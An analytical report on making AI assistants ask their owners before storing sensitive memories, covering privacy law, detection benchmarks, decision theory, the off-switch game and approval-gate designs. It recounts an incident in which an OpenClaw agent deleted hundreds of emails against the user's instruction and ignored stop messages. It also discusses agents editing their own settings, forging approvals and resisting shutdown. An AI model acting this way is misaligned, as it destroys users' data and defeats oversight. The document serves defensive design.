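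Much of what a personal assistant does falls under the GDPR's household exemption. Article 2 excludes processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The preamble gives correspondence and address books as examples and requires that the activity have no connection with a profession or business. An owner who keeps a private note about a friend's divorce would normally be exempt, so the friend would have no claim against the owner under the GDPR.

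The exemption protects only the owner. According to the preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing, so the host of an online assistant can't rely on the exemption for its own processing. The owner also loses it when the same assistant handles work, as with the customer database. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union read the word "purely" strictly and denied the exemption, under an earlier law with the same wording, to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public street. AEPD's guidance on agents expressly leaves out domestic use, although it notes that compliance issues may arise there too.

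An exempt owner may therefore be free to store information about the divorce, even though the friend faces the same risk as before. An agent that only followed the law would never ask the owner about it.

### How well software recognises sensitive data

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether a model can label an agent's tools by their consequences. The tools came from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Three people labelled 120 tools using only each tool's name, description and input format. Their labels included whether a tool handled health, identity or credential, financial, location or personal-communication data. They agreed closely on this, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

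Yan then gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, refining its instructions on 20 of the tools and testing it on the other 100. Its data-sensitivity labels matched the people's labels on 77.8% of those 100. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so agreement might have been higher on an ordinary selection. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, four of them received different data-sensitivity labels from one run to the next. Ten clear tools always received the same labels.

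To see what such errors would do in practice, Yan simulated a ban on each category of action, such as deleting or spending. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of banned tools that passed without review to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model made many of its mistakes with high confidence, so this precaution couldn't catch them. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

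An approval gate has to inspect the content of each record, not just the label on the tool that saves it. An assistant may save the password and the morning preference with the same "save note" tool, and that tool's label would be the same for both.

Results from tests on memory content vary widely depending on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues generated user profiles and conversations and checked whether SP-Mem found the private values before storage. It found 99.2% of them (recall), and 96.5% of what it flagged was private (precision). But the researchers generated the private values from the same list of 37 types that the system looks for. The test therefore shows that software can recognise known types in artificial conversations. It doesn't show how the software would handle a private fact of a type that isn't on the list.

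Chen and colleagues set a harder test, in which software had to find the private passage in an artificial conversation and assign the right level and type. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 78% recall and 65% precision. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81% and 79%, and the best of the small models the researchers trained for the task reached 87% on both. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small and much faster program, scored only 34% and 40%. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to its eight broad categories and its weakness in Chinese, the language of half the conversations. The scores give partial credit for a correct passage with the wrong label, so 78% recall doesn't mean the model missed exactly 22% of the private passages.

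The mix of conversations also affects the scores. In Chen and colleagues' own test set, about 81% of messages contained something private. In a second set, which they consider closer to real use, about 22% did. On this second set, GPT-5.2 reached 89% recall and 88% precision, and even the Privacy Filter reached about 86% on both measures. Chen and colleagues also trained their models on conversations built the same way as their own test set, which probably favours those models on that set.

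The best evidence on real memories is still the small check by Dash and colleagues, in which GPT-4o often disagreed with the two human annotators. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, so part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line, and a better model can't remove that part. Other memory benchmarks don't test the decision to store. *PersistBench* (2026), for example, supplies memories and tests whether a model uses them where they don't belong.

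### What the errors mean for 1,000 writes

Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the data is sensitive. The following illustration combines the 7% share of special-category data in the ChatGPT memories studied by Dash and colleagues with the 14% and 4% rates from Yan's simulated ban. Nobody has measured these rates together on proposed memory writes.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 writes and 70 of them are sensitive. With a miss rate of 14%, the gate misses about 10 and flags the other 60 for a question. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, it also flags about 37 of the 930 harmless writes. The owner therefore gets about 97 questions, 37 of them needless. In general, the number of questions is S(1 − m) + (N − S)f, where N is the number of writes, S is the number of sensitive writes, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

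| Assumptions for 1,000 writes | Questions | Needless questions | Missed writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 sensitive, 14% missed, 4% false alarms | 97 | 37 | 10 |
| 70 sensitive, doubtful cases go to the owner (11% and 7%) | 127 | 65 | 8 |
| 7 sensitive, 14% missed, 4% false alarms | 46 | 40 | 1 |

Referring doubtful cases to the owner prevents about two missed writes and adds about 28 needless questions, or 13 for each missed write it prevents. If a narrower definition of sensitive data covers only 7 of the 1,000 writes, the owner sees fewer than half as many questions, but almost nine in ten are needless. This is because nearly all the false alarms come from harmless writes, and the narrower definition classes slightly more writes as harmless. Narrowing the definition therefore does little to keep the owner from losing patience unless the software also raises fewer false alarms.

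A thousand writes can take a long time to accumulate. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 donors with saved memories had about 32 each. It would take about 32 such people to reach 1,000, and each would see about three questions. An always-on agent that takes notes on every email could reach 1,000 much sooner.

The number of missed writes also doesn't show how sensitive the missed data was. Missing one database password could do far more harm than missing ten dental appointments, because it could expose every customer. Searching each record for text in the format of a credential before the model sees it takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The search won't find a password that looks like an ordinary word, but it can catch many credentials the model would miss.

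## Working out when a question is worth asking

When the gate flags a record as sensitive, the agent can store it, leave it out or ask the owner. In decision theory, these options are compared by expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The best option has the highest expected value.

### Thresholds for storing, asking and leaving out

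Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this idea to software that acts on a guess about what its user wants. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and could draft a calendar appointment from it. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

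Let p be the probability that the user has the goal G. The expected value of action A is p·u(A,G) + (1 − p)·u(A,¬G), where u(A,G) is the value of acting when the user has the goal and u(A,¬G) is the value when the user doesn't. The formulas for doing nothing and asking have the same form, so the expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against p. Doing nothing is best when p is low, and acting is best when p is high. Asking is usually best in between, because an unwelcome question does less harm than an unwelcome action. The program only has to compare p with the two thresholds where the lines cross and the best option changes.

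For a memory write, p is the probability that the owner wants the record stored. Suppose that a wanted record is worth 1, an unwanted one costs 10, and a question costs 0.2 in time and attention. Leaving a record out is worth 0. Suppose also that the owner always answers rightly. The three options then have these expected values:

- Storing without asking: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.
- Leaving the record out: 0.
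- Asking: p − 0.2, because the owner approves every wanted record, rejects every unwanted one and spends 0.2 either way.

Asking is better than leaving the record out when p − 0.2 > 0, so p must be above 0.2. Asking is better than storing the record when p − 0.2 > 11p − 10. This rearranges to 9.8 > 10p, so p must be below 0.98.

| Chance that the owner wants the record | Store unasked | Leave out | Ask | Best choice |
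|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −8.90 | 0 | −0.10 | Leave out |
| 0.50 | −4.50 | 0 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.80 | −1.20 | 0 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.79 | Store |

In general, suppose a wanted record has value b, an unwanted one does harm h, and a question imposes a burden c. Asking is best when p, the probability that the owner wants the record, lies between c/b and 1 − c/h. The lower limit falls as the record becomes more useful, and the upper limit rises as its potential harm grows. If c is larger than bh/(b + h), the lower limit is above the upper one and asking is never best. In the example, this happens when c exceeds about 0.91.

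The four items from the assistant's day give different results because their values differ. The numbers here are only illustrations. The harm from an unwanted note about morning meetings might be 0.5, which puts the upper limit at 0.6. The owner has just said that mornings are better, so p is well above 0.6 and the agent should store the note without asking. If the chance that the owner wants the epilepsy diagnosis stored is 0.6, storing it without asking yields −3.4 and asking yields 0.4.

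Storing the database password would save a small step, worth perhaps 0.1. The burden of interrupting the owner outweighs that benefit, so asking would be a net loss even if the owner were certain to say yes. Storing the password without asking would be worse still, because the possible harm is so large. The agent should therefore not store it, and a standing rule never to store such passwords gives the same result without any calculation.

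The simple version doesn't cover the friend's divorce, because the owner's answer shows only what the owner wants. If storing the record is worth 1 to the owner but does an expected harm of 3 to the friend, the expected net loss is 2 even if the owner approves. Whoever sets the values has to decide whether to count the harm to the friend.

How much a question disrupts the owner also depends on when it arrives. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long email than a short one before accepting help, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. Under an ask-first rule, the agent loses very little by waiting, because the diagnosis stays in its working context until the session ends. If waiting for a pause cuts the disruption from 0.2 to 0.05, asking becomes the best choice for any p between 0.05 and 0.995.

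### Why an ask-first rule drops the upper threshold

By this arithmetic, an agent that is 99% sure its owner wants the diagnosis stored should store it without asking, which an ask-first rule forbids. The rule can look wasteful because the owner will almost always say yes.

An agent may need to ask even when it is almost sure of the answer, because an answer can grant permission as well as information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a more general model, includes authorisation among the things an answer can change. A question has no positive information value if it would change neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorisation, nor the value of its next actions. If the agent is 99% sure that its owner will say yes, a yes hardly changes its estimate, but it does change what the agent may do. Where the GDPR requires explicit consent, a 99%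 chance that someone would consent does not meet the requirement.

The other reason is that following the rule loses little when the agent's estimate is right and prevents a much larger loss when it is wrong. If the owner does want every record that the agent rates at 99%, asking loses 0.2 per record. If the true chance that the owner wants some of them is only 80%, storing those without asking yields an average of −1.2 each, compared with 0.6 for asking, a loss of 1.8. The rule therefore gives a better result overall if more than one in ten of the agent's near-certain cases are really 80% cases.

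Because the agent can't store the record without asking, it can only ask or leave the record out, so the lower threshold still applies. An agent that puts the chance of approval at 5% should usually drop the record silently. If the owner would have approved, little is usually lost, because they can mention the fact again. But if forgetting a peanut allergy could put the owner in hospital, b is large and c/b is close to 0, so the agent should ask even when approval seems unlikely.

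### The off-switch game

So far, a designer has required the agent to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that is trying to serve a person would choose to wait for that person's decision. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U.

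A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value given what the robot believes. Without waiting, the robot could at best pick the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. The gain from waiting is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from asking can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The original game doesn't count the demand on the human's attention, so an assistant has to subtract that from the gain.

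For a memory write, acting means storing the record, and the off switch stands for refusing that one record. U is 1 with probability p and −10 otherwise. At p = 0.8, asking gives an expected value of E[max(U, 0)] = 0.8. Without asking, the agent would leave the record out and get 0, because E[U] is −1.2. The gain from asking is therefore 0.8, or 0.6 after subtracting 0.2 for the question, as in the table. At p = 0.95, the agent would otherwise store the record for an expected 0.45, so the gain is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, or 0.3 after the same subtraction. The gain before subtraction is largest at p = 10/11, about 0.91, where storing the record and leaving it out have equal expected value.

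The gain comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the robot's belief about U as a bell curve and found that the incentive to wait falls to zero as the curve narrows. If the expected value of an action is 1, waiting adds about 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, about 0.08 when it is 1 and about 0.004 when it is 0.5. If each question reduces the value by 0.2, only the most uncertain of these three robots should ask.

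This calculation depends on how uncertain the agent is, whether or not that uncertainty is justified. Suppose the true chance that the owner wants a record is 0.8 but the agent puts it at 0.99. The agent calculates that asking would gain 0.1, which is less than the loss from interrupting the owner, so it stores the record for an expected value of −1.2. Underconfidence does less harm here. If the agent puts p at 0.5 when it is really 0.995, it asks and gets about 0.8 instead of 0.95. But an agent that is unsure about everything interrupts its owner constantly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident agent will be ineffective and an overconfident one will be hard to correct.

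### An owner who makes mistakes

An owner who approves requests without reading them gives the agent much less information. If the owner approves every wanted record but stops only a share s of the unwanted ones, asking is worth p − 10(1 − p)(1 − s) − 0.2. At p = 0.8, storing without asking yields −1.2 and leaving the record out yields 0, regardless of the owner, but the value of asking depends heavily on s.

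| Unwanted records the owner stops | Value of asking at p = 0.8 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | Ask |
| 90% | 0.40 | Ask |
| 70% | 0 | Ask or leave out |
| 50% | −0.40 | Leave out |
| 13.6% | −1.13 | Leave out |
| 0% | −1.40 | Leave out |

Researchers measured the 13.6% rate in people reviewing dangerous commands, not memory writes, so it only illustrates how a poor reviewer would affect the calculation. Asking such an owner is barely better than storing the record without asking. If the owner approves everything, asking is worse, because the agent stores the same records and the owner also loses time.

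With an owner this careless, asking isn't the best choice at any value of p. It beats leaving the record out only when p is above about 0.92, and it beats storing without asking only when p is below about 0.85. With the values used here, a question is worth asking at some value of p only if the owner stops more than 22% of unwanted records. Making the request easier to judge can therefore help more than improving the agent's estimate of p.

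Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a human who makes milder errors. This human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and β measures how random the choices are. The human is rational when β is near 0 and allows about half of all actions when β is very large. Errors are most common when little is at stake, and the human allows a harmful action less than half the time. An owner who stops 13.6% of unwanted records approves 86.4% of them, which no value of β can produce. Approval fatigue is therefore worse than this model's worst case, because a tired owner leans towards yes.

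The paper's more general result covers any pattern of human choices when the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is worth σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C), where π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the owner's answers don't depend on the merits of the record, the first term is zero and waiting can't gain anything.

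Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states more generally that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off when it is too certain of what a human wants and knows the human to be irrational. An assistant could reason the same way about a careless owner and start storing sensitive records on its own judgement. Under an ask-first rule, an owner's poor reviewing should only be a reason for the assistant to store less. Unlike the toddler, an adult owner with approval fatigue might also pay attention again if asked fewer and clearer questions.

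### Can a language model do the calculation?

LookOut used a classifier built to recognise one goal, but a language model has to estimate the probabilities for any record that comes up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested whether models can do this when a request is ambiguous. In their method, the model lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. It then predicts the answers to a few closed questions and revises its probabilities for each predicted answer. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain outweighs the burden of asking. Otherwise, it acts.

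The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Instructing the model to ask when necessary gave inconsistent and generally worse results, which is a reason to doubt instructions like OpenClaw's old "When in doubt, ask". Having the model ask whenever its stated confidence fell below a fixed threshold worked well only if the researchers tuned that threshold to the task and the penalty for asking.

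The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In tests that mixed animal guessing with medical diagnosis, Gemini using the method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0, so the model kept asking after questions had stopped being worthwhile. These penalties aren't comparable with the 0.2 in the worked example, because the agent could ask many questions about each task. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diagnosis than for guessing animals.

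*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It compared agents that had a limited budget for interrupting the user. Agents that chose their questions with a value-of-information test asked about as many questions as the ordinary budgeted agents, but the questions were less valuable and the agents' reward was 4.5 points lower. The test measured how much a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, but did not measure how much was at stake. That omission would matter a great deal for memory writes, because a small doubt about a password deserves more attention than a large doubt about a seat preference.

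These experiments suggest that a model can rank questions by usefulness, but that a designer shouldn't rely on it to find exactly when asking stops being worthwhile. None of the experiments involved storing data, and the questions were mostly about what the user wanted done.

### How the need to ask falls with experience

An owner who has answered the same kind of question ten times will expect the agent to have learned from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how far an agent can reduce its questions when some mistakes are irreparable. Most learning algorithms try every kind of action and keep what works. That isn't acceptable when one of those actions is putting a customer database password in a file that others can read.

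In the model, the agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of getting through that step without catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of all the payoffs, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

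The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want an agent whose regret and share of steps spent asking both approach zero as T grows.

The model also assumes local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's answer from situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

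Plaut and colleagues first prove that, even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. If the share of steps at which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the next. An agent that rarely asks gets no answer for most sections and has to guess. Local generalisation keeps the risk from each wrong guess small, but there are so many wrong guesses that a catastrophe becomes almost certain. For an assistant, the equivalent would be an owner whose wishes about one topic revealed nothing about their wishes on any other.

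The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies simple enough to learn. Simplicity here is measured by the set's VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard ways to gauge how many patterns of choices a set can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place.

Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Before it acts on a policy's recommendation, it finds the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate.

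If each situation has n numerical features, the regret is at most of the order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms and constants. The number of questions is at most of the order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a question shrinks slowly, like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving that share takes 64 times as many steps with one feature, and about four million times as many with five. These are upper limits, so a real agent might do much better.

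In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also do their job well and whose actions affect what happens next. The new bound shrinks faster, so halving the share takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with five. They say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that its number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when there are many features. They also suggest giving the agent existing data at the start so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking, much as an assistant might predict permissions from its owner's past choices.

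The numbers are of little practical use, but the structure of the algorithm carries over to an ask-first rule. The agent should have less need to ask when an item resembles ones the owner has already judged, regardless of how long the agent has been in use. If the owner has approved storing "no hire cars" and a note about a follow-up appointment at the clinic, a note about the next appointment closely resembles one already approved. A friend's secret may be unlike anything the owner has judged, so the agent should ask about it or leave it out, even after three years of use.

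Similarity is hard to measure for private facts. A peanut allergy and an HIV diagnosis are both health data, and software that compares records by meaning may place them close together, yet many owners would let an agent store the first but not the second. Plaut and colleagues' method requires the agent to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, though not to know which features matter. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

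The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, because regret compares the agent with the person it learns from. An agent that perfectly copies a careless owner has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to do without the application if no such mentor exists.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about calculations like these is that nobody knows how bad each outcome would be. A leaked diagnosis has no market price, and the 10 in the worked example is made up. Horvitz replied that people can set the thresholds directly. LookOut let its users either assign values to the outcomes or choose the two probabilities at which it would ask and act. A threshold still implies a judgement about how bad the outcomes are. An upper limit of 0.98 means that one unwanted record is as bad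 as 50 questions, and an owner may find it easier to say whether that sounds right than to assign a value to the record.

The best choice is also often the same over a wide range of costs. At p = 0.8, asking a reliable owner is better than storing without asking whenever an unwanted record costs more than 1, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 5 or 500. The result is more sensitive to the cost of the question, which is hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues give every question the same cost, c, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. The fiftieth request of the day probably costs more than the first, because it also makes the owner less careful with the fifty-first.

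A second difficulty is that the harm from a stored record comes late. LookOut could check its guesses within minutes by seeing whether the user opened the calendar. If an assistant stores a diagnosis, there may be no visible harm until an insurer sees it two years later, and even then nobody may make the connection. Plaut and colleagues' work partly addresses this, because their agent learns without ever observing the results of its actions. But their mentor has to know what is safe, and an owner can only guess who will read the record in two years. Asking an owner who guesses badly is worth less, just as it is with an owner who stops too few unwanted records. Short expiry dates help somewhat, because it is easier to judge the next three months than the next ten years.

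The hardest objection to answer concerns p. The agent that would store a record also estimates whether it needs to ask, so an overconfident agent skips the questions that would have corrected it. This worry is realistic, since Yan found that a model made many of its labelling mistakes with high confidence, and Dong and colleagues found poorer probability estimates in medicine, one of the areas where an ask-first rule matters most.

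For the most sensitive kinds of data, the decision to store should not depend on the agent's estimate. If the rule always requires a question before storing health data, an agent that puts p at 0.99 still has to ask, with a penalty of 0.2. The agent can still err by leaving out something useful or by failing to recognise that a record concerns health.

For everything else, the designer can test the agent's estimates by having it ask about a small random sample of the records it would otherwise have stored without asking, much as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks at random. If the agent estimates a 99% chance that the owner would approve and the true figure is 80%, twenty questions will lead to four refusals on average, whereas a correct estimate would usually lead to none. The designer can then lower the agent's estimates or extend the ask-first rule to that kind of record. The test works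 only if the owner reads the questions, because an owner who approves everything will make any agent look well calibrated.

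## Making the rule bind the agent

All of this assumes the agent can't skip the question. A designer can write an ask-first rule into the text the model reads, as OpenClaw's template does with its line on secrets. The model then has to notice the rule, interpret it correctly and follow it every time. The designer can instead build the rule into the software that carries out the model's actions. The model can still propose to store a diagnosis, but the software doesn't store it until the owner has answered.

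### The inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced her posts and described her screenshots. The agent started deleting mail in bulk, and a comment in one of its commands read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm Yue asked from her phone what it was doing and told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all the processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry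 *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction, in which the software replaces older text with a shorter summary when a model's working context is nearly full. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Her instruction was in the older text, and losing it meant the model could continue the clean-up without the condition she had attached.

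This is the most plausible account, but it is Yue's inference. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says only that she "believes" compaction was the cause. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because a model can write such an apology from the complaint in front of it, even if the instruction was missing from its context during the deletion. Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue sent them while the deletion was under way. The software may have held them until the running task finished, or the model may have disregarded them.

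Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. The mistake is easy to make because a successful test in a short session doesn't show what the agent will do after compaction.

Having software put important instructions back into the context after every compaction would prevent this failure. But the model could still misread an instruction, or follow a contrary one hidden in an email, since instructions and data reach it as the same kind of text. A gate on the delete command would have worked no matter what the summary left out, because the gate's settings are outside the model's context.

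Yue at least noticed that something was wrong, but an agent that lost an instruction to ask before storing health data would save the diagnosis without its owner noticing.

### How a gate handles one write

Suppose the assistant proposes to store "Owner has epilepsy, diagnosed this month". A gate would handle the write in five steps:

1. It intercepts the write. The model asks to run the "save note" tool with the text of the record, and the software passes this request to the gate before running the tool. Programmers call such an interception point a hook. The gate sees the request even if the model has lost every instruction about privacy.
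2. It checks the record against the owner's standing rules, searches it for credentials and has a classifier look for sensitive topics. The result is to allow the write, refuse it or ask.
3. It holds the record in a separate place that the agent can't search and that backups skip. This holding area is also a store. If the owner goes away for a month, the diagnosis could stay there for a month, so the gate needs to delete unanswered requests after a short time.
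4. It asks the owner, using the text of the held record. If the agent wrote the request instead, a confused or manipulated agent could describe the diagnosis as "travel preferences". The answer must also reach the gate through a channel the agent can't use. Otherwise an agent with access to the owner's messages could send the "yes" itself.
5. It stores the approved text or deletes it. The gate writes the held copy itself, because if the agent called the tool again after approval, it could send different text. Each approval covers one record, so a reworded version of a rejected record counts as a new request.

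The gate can also fail, for example if its classifier crashes or it loses its connection to the owner's phone. It should then block the write, which engineers call failing closed. According to NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope*, OpenClaw already does this for tool calls in general. It blocks a tool call if a hook on that call produces an error, and it treats a plugin's approval request as denied if nobody answers in time.

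### Writes that bypass the memory tool

A hook on the "save note" tool catches only the writes that use it. The agent and its software can put the same diagnosis into persistent memory in several other ways:

- Files: The agent may save a draft letter that mentions the diagnosis, or write to a file with a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. A shell command can write a file in so many ways that checking the text of each command isn't reliable.
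- Logs: Many systems log every tool call with its full arguments. Such a log would store the diagnosis at the moment the gate intercepts it, even if the owner then says no.
- Transcripts: The software may keep the whole conversation so that the owner can resume it later. The transcript contains the original message about the clinic and possibly the approval request.
- Automatic summaries: When a background job summarises the day or compacts a long session, the agent doesn't call a tool, so a hook on its tools has nothing to intercept.
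- Helper agents: An agent may hand part of a task to another agent and pass on the context. The helper may have its own notes and its own tools, without the first agent's hooks.

Controlling writes to each store is more reliable than adding a hook to every tool, which would be tedious and would fail if the designer missed one. The operating system lets only the gate's user account write to the memory folder, while the agent and its helpers run under a different account. If the designer forgets a tool, its attempts to write to memory fail. The summariser submits its text to the gate like everything else.

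Logs and transcripts need separate treatment because the agent can't work without its current conversation. Like the record of a refusal, the log can name the kind of data and omit the text. Software can delete transcripts after a few days, or at least exclude them from the agent's searches and summary-writing jobs. An owner who wants to resume old conversations has to accept that the transcripts will contain data that the agent's memory doesn't.

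### Existing parts: NemoClaw, Letta and Microsoft's framework

Developers can already get parts of such a gate. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's security software for running OpenClaw agents, has a scanner that runs as a hook before each tool call, according to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*. When the agent tries to write to or edit a memory or workspace file, the scanner searches the text for 14 patterns typical of API keys, access tokens and private keys. If it finds any, it blocks the write and returns an error listing them. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) confirms that the scan happens before anything is written to disk.

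The scanner never asks the owner, and the owner has no setting to turn it off. That works for credentials, but the scanner wouldn't stop the agent from storing the epilepsy diagnosis or the friend's divorce.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the scanner misses files the agent writes with a shell command, misses secrets in encoded form, and doesn't run in OpenClaw's local mode. It describes the scanner as one layer of defence among several and doesn't claim that it controls the file system.

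The same document shows how an agent could weaken its own restrictions. By default, NemoClaw lets the agent write to the folder that contains OpenClaw's configuration, and NVIDIA warns that the agent could use this access to change its own settings. A command called "shields up" locks the configuration, and NVIDIA recommends it for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work. But it also locks the memory folder, so the agent can no longer save notes there. An ask-first rule needs a setting between these two that lets the gate write to the memory folder but not the agent.

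Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, lets developers require approval for particular tools. According to Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, an agent that calls one of these tools pauses and sends a request with the tool's name and exact arguments. The person can approve the call, or deny it and give a reason. In Letta's example, an agent tries to delete all test data from a database. The person denies the call and says to delete only records older than 30 days. The agent then proposes a narrower command, which also needs approval. An owner could similarly tell the assistant to leave out the diagnosis and keep "no hire cars".

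Letta's approvals apply to whole tools. If a developer requires approval for the tool that saves notes, the agent asks before saving a preference for mornings as well as a diagnosis. The developer might create a separate tool for sensitive notes and require approval only for that, but the model would then choose which tool to use, and the rule would again depend on the model following it. The approval check therefore has to inspect the text of the note. Developers who add the requirement later by changing a tool's default also have to change the setting on each agent that already has the tool, because the new default applies only to agents that receive the tool afterwards.

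Microsoft's Agent Framework can make approval depend on the content of a tool call. The tutorial *Agent Harness* (Microsoft, 2026) builds a personal finance assistant and marks its trading tool as requiring approval. It then adds a short function that automatically approves trades under $1,000 and leaves the rest to the user. A developer could write a similar function that automatically approves a note only if a check finds no sensitive content.

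The framework's prompt also lets the owner approve all later calls to the same tool, or only calls with identical arguments, for the rest of the session. Neither option suits memory writes. An owner who chose the first for a note about morning meetings would also approve storing a diagnosis an hour later. The second would rarely apply, because two notes seldom have identical text.

The tutorial includes two kinds of persistent memory, and an approval rule on the agent's tools could cover only one of them. With file memory, the agent decides to save a document, such as a list of shares to watch, and makes a tool call that a hook could intercept. The tutorial mentions an approval prompt when the agent saves a report to the user's files, but none when it saves the list to file memory. With Foundry memory, which developers have to switch on, Microsoft's cloud service extracts facts from the conversation.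 If the user says "I'm a conservative investor saving for a house in two years", the service stores that without any decision by the agent, so a rule on the agent's tools would not catch it. To apply an ask-first rule, the developer would have to leave Foundry memory off or filter what reaches it.

### Who enforces the rule in practice

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting individual users set an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The survey covers agents' actions in general, of which memory writes are one kind, but it shows what enforces a user's rule. Some systems appear in more than one row of the table.

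| What checks whether an action follows the rule | Proposals | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing apart from the agent's own compliance | 1 | Claude Cowork |
| The outside company that provides the tool | 1 | None |
| A model that judges each action | 3 | Claude, Codex |
| Code that a model has written | 4 | None |
| Ordinary software that uses no model | 12 | Claude |
| The user, who decides at the time | 3 | Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, ChatGPT chat mode |

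ChatGPT's agent mode isn't in the table because Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for its remote browser. The agent freely took actions there, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode.

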